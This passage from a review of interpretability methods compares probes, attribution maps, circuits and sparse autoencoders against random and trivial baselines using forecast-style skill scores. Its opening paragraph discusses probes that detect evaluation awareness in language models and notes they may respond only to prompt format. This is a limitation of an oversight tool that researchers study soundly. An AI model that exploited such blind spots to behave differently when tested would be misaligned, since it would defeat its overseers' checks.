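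Neither control rules out the possibility that a probe relies on surface features of the text, such as its format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* took its test prompts from the MASK benchmark and its ordinary ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the two sets differ in much more than purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts into other formats, matched their lengths, and concluded that probes for evaluation awareness may be responding to format. It tested only linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, but the problem is likely to be widespread because benchmarks tend to have a recognisable format.

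An untrained network would be a useful reference here. The random BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* preserved enough of a film review's wording to reveal its sentiment, so a random network would probably separate MASK from WildChat as well. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on benchmark questions, requires two controls: random labels and the strongest classifier its authors can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

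*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only three-to-five-character fragments of words. It also includes a "random projection" control, which compresses h to 64 random combinations of its components and trains a new probe on them. The compressed vector can still hold much of the original information, so this control is not a no-skill reference, despite its name. A high score for it would show that the information is spread widely and would not discredit the probe.

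### Predicting activations from features

Correlated properties are a problem even when researchers choose the text carefully. Many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may really be recognising words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with this by reversing the prediction. Their *encoding probe* uses known features of the input to predict the model's activations:

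1. Describe each word or slice of audio by several sets of features, such as grammar, word meaning and the speaker's identity.
2. Fit a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, from all the features to the activations.
3. Measure the share of the activations' variance that the regression fails to explain on new data.
4. Remove one set of features, refit, and see how much that share rises.

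If the grammar features only duplicate what the word vectors already contain, the regression explains just as much without them. The comparison also gives a skill score, with the reduced regression as the reference: 1 − (unexplained share with all features) / (unexplained share without one set).

In the encoding probe of wav2vec2, a speech model, speech sounds and acoustic features each contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. Ordinary probes might suggest that the model mainly represents voices, since at their best layers they identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. After Shen and colleagues retrained the model to identify speakers, the speaker's identity accounted for nearly all the explained variance in the top layers. Ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds there, although those sounds contributed almost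 nothing to the encoding probe.

In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse even when the regression kept the word vectors. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode grammar beyond what word identity explains. But their grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so some of the gain may come from position rather than grammar. Removing position and length separately would show how much each contributes.

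The size of a feature set also affects its score. The word-meaning set had 100 numbers per word and the acoustic set had 25. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word-meaning set to 25 numbers, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. They therefore trust comparisons of one kind of feature across models more than rankings of different kinds within a model. Like an ordinary probe, the method measures only association.

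## Do attribution maps and circuits beat random choices?

An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of the input produced a particular answer. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network, so researchers test these maps indirectly, and the tests disagree. In the largest test, three popular methods picked out important pixels no better than random selection. But one of the three, integrated gradients, has positive skill in a climate study that uses the forecasters' formula.

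### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method, *gradient saliency*, measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if one input changed slightly. For a photograph, this gives a *saliency map* with one value per pixel.

A gradient can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose a classifier rates how negative a film review is with the formula

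score = min(a, 1) + 0.1b

where a is the number of times "tedious" appears and b is the number of times "the" appears. The classifier stops counting "tedious" after the first one. A review with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 1.1. A third "tedious" would change nothing, so the gradient is 0 for "tedious" and 0.1 for "the", and the map ranks the two words the wrong way round.

*Integrated gradients* corrects this by choosing a starting point, the *baseline input*, and moving from there to the actual input in a straight line:

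attribution of an input = (its actual value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the line

If the baseline input is an empty review, a goes from 0 to 2. The score's gradient with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5, so "tedious" gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. "The" gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The attributions always add up to the review's score minus the baseline's, here 1.1 − 0.

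If the baseline input is a review that already contains one "tedious", the method scores "tedious" 0 and "the" 0.1. These scores are also correct, because the second "tedious" added nothing to the effect of the first.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

The baseline input is part of the question put to the attribution method, whereas a reference is a rival that the method has to beat. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the question matters. They trained a network to look at a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global average without that year's natural fluctuations. For a simulated 2022, it answered 15.4 °C. They then explained that one answer from four baseline inputs:

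| Baseline input | Network's answer for it | Attributions add up to | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | The tropics and mid-latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The North Pacific, the Southern Ocean |
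| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the 19th century, but very little in explaining why the Earth is warmer than 0 °C. A second method, Deep SHAP, gave almost identical maps whenever it used the same baseline input, so two methods may seem to disagree only because they are explaining differences from different baselines.

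Some attribution methods set the baseline input implicitly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that multiplying each input by its gradient assumes a baseline of zero, which is climatology when the data are standardised departures from the average. But climatology here is only the starting point of the explanation, so a skill score would still need a rival attribution map for comparison.

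### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and redraws the map at each step. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

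| Method | Result as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the two methods above | No change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | The signs were scrambled, but the object was still visible |

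Both methods in the last row multiply the gradient by the input, so their maps can look meaningful even when the gradient is random. If the photograph shows a bird, the map will still contain the bird's outline. In a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for trained and random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector has no access to the model, so it is the visual counterpart of a text-only reference, yet its output looked strikingly similar to that of several saliency methods. They explain the resemblance using a single-layer network, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a patch of even colour, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the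 edge shows up in the map whatever the network has learned.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for both networks may highlight it, and their similarity then can't show whether the method works. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

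This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The unchanged X-ray maps still count against it, because someone who uses the method on X-rays can't choose a more convenient task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model, but doubt that a requirement this easy to meet can separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. The test often compares maps with a measure called structural similarity, and counts a low value as success. One factor in that measure is

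(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (sum of their variances + C)

where C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to 0 and they get almost the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration agrees: a gradient map and a random map had a similarity of 0.0003. No method can show skill against a random map on this test, because the random map is already nearly perfect. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they passed.

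Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when some layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore the grass in a photograph, randomising the layers above them can't make the grass relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay important. By their theorem, if two equally large groups of units have random weights and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely change the output.

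Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They conclude that randomisation can serve as a yes-or-no check but can't rank the methods that pass. The argument is convincing, so the original failures are best read as warnings about particular uses.

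### Removing the important pixels

A natural way to score a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network still works, but deletion also makes the image look strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this strangeness. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

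Their test therefore retrains:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy.

Lower accuracy is better for the method, since it means the pixels it chose were hard to do without. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and an edge detector. They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the others. The skill scores below are for removing 90% of pixels, and they treat 0.1% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, as perfect.

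| Ranking | Top half removed | Only the bottom tenth left | Only the top tenth left | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13% | 63.53% | 63.60% | 0 |
| Edge detector | 71.61% | 65.94% | 65.79% | −0.04 |
| Gradient | 70.97% | 66.75% | 67.63% | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03% | 68.20% | 70.38% | −0.07 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.18% | 70.38% | 71.03% | −0.11 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.55% | 11.09% | 63.25% | +0.83 |

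All three basic methods lost to the random ranking, and the results on photographs of birds and food were similar. The one exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient on 15 noisy copies of an image and averages the squares. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the 15 maps, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did very badly. On the bird photographs, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%.

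The third and fourth columns suggest that the negative scores need careful reading. For the three basic methods, the "least important" and "most important" tenths were both more useful to a new network than a random tenth. An uninformative ranking would have matched the random one in both columns.

One likely cause is that these rankings put strongly negative pixels at the bottom, although a pixel that counts against an answer can be as informative as one that counts for it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

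The blanked-out pixels may also form a pattern that reveals the object's shape, which a random pattern can't do. The edge detector's results fit this explanation. New networks learned more from its bottom tenth than from a random tenth, even though the bottom tenth contains the smoothest parts of the image. The test therefore shows that the signed rankings don't identify which pixels a classifier can do without, but it is weaker evidence that gradients contain no information about importance.

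The winners may also have had an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same kind of test on small photographs. Removing 70% of the pixels according to integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or Deep SHAP did not reduce accuracy. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and blurring one method's map improved its score. Deleting pixels according to a smooth map removes whole patches, which a network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove entire objects. A fairer baseline for these two methods would be to delete random patches of the same size.

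### The forecasters' formula applied to explanations

The closest precedent for scoring interpretability tools like weather forecasts comes from climate science. Bommer and colleagues take their skill score from the forecasting literature, citing a 1985 work by Murphy and Daan. They use the same formula that was used to calculate Finley's skill, with a random map as the reference, in which each pixel's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

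They trained two networks to tell which decade a map of simulated temperatures came from. One was an MLP, which was right 67% of the time, and the other was a convolutional network, which was right 71% of the time. They then scored the explanation methods on five properties, with two measures for each, and averaged over 50 samples. The results for the MLP were:

| Property | Question | Skill against a random map |
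|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the map stay similar when the input changes slightly? | 0.85 to 0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Does masking the top pixels change the answer? | Up to 0.6, but negative for gradient-type methods on one measure |
| Complexity | Is the map concentrated on a few pixels? | Low on one measure, up to 0.47 on the other |
| Localisation | Are the top pixels in the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known sign of climate change? | Low for every method |
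| Randomisation | Does the map change with the class explained, or with the weights? | 0.10 to 0.58 for the class, 0.58 to 0.99 for the weights |

No method scored best on every property. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and one version of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the network's score back from layer to layer, were the most faithful. The plain gradient and its noise-averaged variants changed more when the network's weights were randomised. The convolutional network gave similar results for faithfulness and randomisation, but results for the other three properties depended on the type of network.

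Integrated gradients beats a random map in Bommer and colleagues' test but loses to a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' test. One important difference is that Bommer and colleagues mask pixels without retraining the network.

Bommer and colleagues use the forecasters' formula, but where Murphy recommended the most accurate low-effort method as the reference, they deliberately choose a random map that violates each property as badly as possible. For robustness, they draw a new random map every time the input changes, so the reference is extremely unstable. A map that never changed, the counterpart of persistence, would have a perfect robustness skill of 1 and would beat every method they tested. A score of 0.85 to 0.93 is therefore poor evidence that a method explains anything.

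For random weights they do the reverse and keep the random map fixed, because fresh noise would score almost perfectly, as Binder and colleagues proved for structural similarity. A fixed map has a correlation of 1 with itself and a perfect score is 0, so the skill here is 1 minus the correlation between the maps before and after the weights are randomized. Skills of 0.58 to 0.99 therefore correspond to average correlations of 0.42 down to 0.01.

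The perfect score can distort the result too. One localisation measure takes the top tenth of the pixels, 1,368 out of 13,680, and calculates the share that lie in the North Atlantic region. The region has only about 590 pixels, so even a map that ranked all of them at the top would score 0.43, a skill of about 0.40. The highest score across both networks was 0.33, which is quite high compared with the possible 0.43. Bommer and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores on this measure as low and suspect that they chose the wrong region.

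Complexity scores are low for a similar reason. The measure uses entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels a map spreads over. A map that ignored half the globe and weighted the other half evenly would have a skill of only 0.05. To reach 0.5, a map would have to concentrate on about 106 pixels. Bommer and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in climate data, but the logarithm would keep them low for most maps anyway.

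### Attention weights and token rankings

In language models with attention, the *attention weights* determine how much the model draws on each token of a text. They provide an attribution map with no extra computation, and many researchers have read high weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation*. In text classifiers with one attention layer, they found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, with little effect on the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the weights separately for each text doesn't produce a real alternative model. They also tested a classifier that gave every token the same attention. On some of the datasets it did about as well as the original, so learned attention contributed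 little there and those datasets couldn't settle the argument. On others, learned weights were useful even when transferred to a simpler network, while weights trained to be misleading were not. Whether attention weights can serve as explanations therefore depends on the task, and comparing against uniform attention is a simple way to find tasks that can test this.

More recent methods go back to gradients. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how strongly a small change to one input token could move the model's final vector in a chosen direction:

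influence of a token = length of (v × J)

J is the table of sensitivities from that token's input vector to the final vector, and v is the direction. J is computed for a single text, while the Jacobian lens averages similar sensitivities over many texts. If v is the unembedding row of one output token, the formula gives ordinary gradient saliency for that token. The *Fisher Scope* uses the direction that most changes the whole list of output probabilities, which helps when a translation could continue in many ways. The *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of the final vector itself, whose length controls how confident the model is. Each needs only one backward pass.

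Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by ablating tokens in six language models on two datasets, one for word prediction and one for translation. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. This is good evidence of progress among gradient methods, but beating them doesn't by itself establish skill, because Hooker and colleagues' results show that a whole family of methods can do worse than a random ranking.

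For text, a random ranking is easy to beat because nearby words usually matter more than distant ones. One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests recency as a harder baseline. When a Llama model continued a random walk written as a list of numbers, the Temperature Scope attributed most of the influence to the latest numbers. Always ranking the latest tokens first would have produced much the same map without using the model. When the numbers came from a chaotic system with recurring patterns, the Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the current one. Ranking by recency couldn't reproduce that, although a simple search for similar stretches might.

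### Circuits against random circuits

A *circuit* is a small part of a model that researchers believe carries out a particular task. It might consist of 20 of a model's 144 *attention heads*, the units that move information between tokens. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything else in the model and checking whether the model can still do the task.

Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for claims about circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, using randomly drawn circuits for comparison. They examined six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into artificial models behaved as a circuit should, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. A published circuit may therefore preserve the model's behaviour well and still contain parts it doesn't need.

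A random circuit of equal size is easy to beat, because disabling 124 of 144 heads would ruin most models' performance. Suppose the proposed 20-head circuit preserves 80% of the model's performance and random sets of 20 heads preserve 5%. The circuit's skill is then 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. A harder baseline keeps 15 of the circuit's heads and draws the other five at random. If these mixed sets preserve 76%, the full circuit's skill against them is only 0.04/0.24, or 0.17, and its other five heads contribute little more than random ones.

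The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares automated methods for finding circuits on shared tasks. A random baseline is even weaker for these methods, because they may examine many candidates before reporting the best. A search that tried 1,000 circuits should have to beat the best of 1,000 random ones, with both tested on prompts that weren't used to select them.

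## Do sparse autoencoders beat random dictionaries, raw neurons and prompting?

A dictionary of tens of thousands of features will probably contain one that fits any given concept by luck. Trained SAEs clearly beat partly random ones at reconstructing activations, but their lead is smaller on the usual tests of whether the features mean anything, and disappears on one test. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or promote, ordinary probes and prompts usually do better than SAEs.

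### Training and scoring an SAE

An SAE has two halves:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, takes an activation vector x and gives every feature a number, most of which the function f sets to zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its number and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In the classic version, training minimises

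average of |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term penalises bad approximations and the second penalises heavy use of features. A *TopK* SAE instead keeps only the k largest numbers for each token. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. *JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each feature.

The design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that a model stores far more concepts than its vectors have components, which can work if only a few concepts are active at once. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 features for vectors of 2,304 components, and about 160 features are active on a typical token.

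Researchers usually score an SAE in four ways, and each has a trivial method to beat:

| Score | Procedure | What a trivial method gets |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Measure the share of the activations' variance that x̂ captures | 0, for always giving the average vector |
| Automated descriptions | One language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to pick out new texts that activate it | 0.5, for guessing |
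| Sparse probing | Train a probe that sees only the one feature, or the five, most closely tied to a concept | 0.5, for guessing |
| Causal editing | Swap features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still thinks Parisians speak French, then average the success on both kinds of fact | About 0.5, for changing nothing |

Explained variance is already a skill score, because it compares a reconstruction's error with the error from always predicting the average vector, which is the equivalent of a climatology forecast. In causal editing, the equivalent of persistence is changing nothing. This baseline fails on every fact that should change and succeeds on every fact that should stay the same, so its average score is about one half.

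### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained them again with one part random:

- The **Frozen Decoder** has random directions that never change. Its encoder still learns when to use each one.
- The **Frozen Encoder** has random weights that determine what each feature responds to. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
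- The **Soft-Frozen Decoder** starts with random directions and lets them turn, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They added the third after watching an ordinary SAE train. After only 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to the final 0.86, but most of its directions had barely changed.

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with the frozen versions on all four scores. The last column takes 1 as perfect:

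| Score | Trained | Frozen | Skill of the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.04 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the frozen versions "match" the trained ones, but the skill scores vary by task. Full training raises the score by 0.03 in both descriptions and probing, which removes nearly a quarter of the frozen version's errors in descriptions but only a tenth in probing. It removes none in editing. The skill score for descriptions is sensitive to rounding, because elsewhere the paper reports a score of 0.88 for the frozen version, which would lower the skill to 0.17.

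The summary also combines different rivals. The probing figure belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single frozen version did well on everything, as the skill of a trained BatchTopK SAE against each one shows:

| Score (Gemma-2-2B, layer 12) | Against Frozen Decoder | Against Frozen Encoder | Against Soft-Frozen Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
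| Probing, one feature | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Probing, five features | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Causal editing | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

If we follow Murphy's rule and compare the trained SAE with the strongest baseline in each row, its lead is small in single-feature probing and absent in editing. But a baseline also has to be relevant to the claim. Descriptions and probes depend only on when a feature is active, which the Frozen Decoder learns from data, so the Frozen Encoder is the better random baseline for those two tests. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

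The Soft-Frozen Decoder is better seen as a partly trained SAE than as a random dictionary. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper puts the chance that a true feature lies within reach of any starting point at less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but that is the chance of reaching the feature exactly, and it doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6. A tie with this decoder on editing is therefore less damaging to the trained SAE than a tie with random directions. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the decoder's editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the trained SAE's skill rose to 0.12.

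Editing scores from the other layer and model are weak evidence either way, because neither the trained nor the frozen SAEs could do the task there. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, they all scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about the score expected from making no edit.

With three runs of each version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in one-feature probing and 20 of 30 in editing. These results show that SAEs are better than random, but they also support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that a good score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The researchers suggest that the size of the dictionary explains much of the probing result, since a search through 73,728 features will find some that correlate with a concept by chance.

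### Recovering features that the researchers planted

The second evaluation in Korznikov and colleagues uses artificial activations, so it doesn't require knowing what a real model's features are. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, and checked whether the learned directions matched the original ones.

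When all planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the problem was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

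Real features vary greatly in frequency, so a second version used features that appeared from once in 16 samples to once in about 316,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance, like the pooled rainfall scores that Hamill and Juras criticised, barely changes when a method fails on rare cases.

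The planted features appeared independently of each other, unlike those in a real model, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. The experiment is good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can explain much of the variance and still learn the wrong features, but it can't show how often that happens in language models.

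### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than freezing half of the SAE to test its dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so no token had a stable representation.

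A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then used only the description to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model.

The descriptions of features in random networks were often accurate. One feature was active on the word "small", another on "trainers", and a third on "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark". Like the random BERT in the film-review experiment, these networks preserve information about the words they receive, and an SAE can extract it. Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAE may be accurately capturing the little that such a network does.

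To tell these features from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random networks. Only the trained models had features that were both active on many different tokens and accurately described.

This suggests a harder baseline for automated descriptions, a dictionary with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. A feature that detects "small" would have no skill against this baseline, but one that detects several ways of discussing economic growth could. Averaging scores over 100 features hides this difference, because the easy single-token features raise the average for both trained and random networks.

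### Ordinary probes

If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, a probe built from them should need fewer examples and cope better with bad data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and gave each SAE probe the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

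For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them didn't help with scarce data or imbalanced classes either.

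When the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, the SAE probes did worse on average, both with mislabelled training data and with test data that differed from the training data. In one case, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

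An earlier test by other researchers had put SAE probes slightly ahead, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible reason. When both SAE probes and ordinary probes used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use a learned weighted average over the whole text, SAE probes won on only 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

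### Word counts, difference of means and prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detecting a concept and *steering*, or changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from the published labels of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept.

One baseline, the *difference of means*, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Another was a text-only classifier that counts words.

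| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the concept's published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE feature with the published label has a detection skill of −2.55 against word counts. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raises this to +0.03, so much of the failure came from misleading labels. Wu and colleagues accept this explanation. They also point out that word counting benefits from statistical quirks in machine-written text, so it might do worse on natural text. Difference of means has a skill of 0.33 against word counts, which shows that the activations contained information that word counting missed.

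The feature chosen with labelled examples steered no better than the one with the published label, so the quality of the labels can't explain the steering results. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The SAE's steering skill is −0.66 against prompting. It is only −0.04 against difference of means, because the SAE and difference of means both steered badly.

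Some researchers consider prompting an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow prompts. But a prompt is the obvious first thing to try for anyone who wants to control a model, so anyone claiming that SAE steering is useful in practice has to compare it with prompting. The comparison isn't necessary for the weaker claim that a feature has some causal effect.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, did in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

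The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs on concepts that the SAE features already fitted well, while LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. The study shows that the published labels made SAE features look worse at steering than they are, but it doesn't establish that SAE features rival fine-tuning.

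### Raw neurons and Google DeepMind's results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) also compares SAE features with a model's own neurons. Each method must find where the model stores a quantity it has to compute on the way to its answer, such as a carried digit in addition. Across four tasks and five models, SAE features did no better than raw neurons, so the learned dictionary had no skill on this test. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to find directions in the activations that correspond to the quantity.

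That result bears directly on the main argument for SAEs, which researchers introduced because individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. SAE features may still be easier for people to read. *MIB* tests whether they correspond to the steps of a computation, not how readable they are.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update announcing negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and saying it would give SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite the update, along with AxBench, as evidence that other methods often do better than SAEs. Two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped create Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used in AxBench, and also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. They had little reason to want SAEs to fail, but because of this overlap, the team's negative results and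 those of Kantamneni and colleagues aren't fully independent.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Almost every method compared with SAEs in these tests needed someone to name the concept first, and most also needed labelled examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. An SAE learns its dictionary before anyone names a concept, so it might reveal one that no one thought to look for.

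Kantamneni and colleagues give two small examples of features that helped them find flaws in datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one feature told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature led them to sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical.

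The researchers then showed that ordinary logistic regression could have exposed both problems. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because they already knew what to look for, and confirming a discovery is easier than making one. They also grant that SAEs have one theoretical advantage over probes. An SAE can split what separates two classes into several features to inspect one by one, while a probe combines it all into a single direction.

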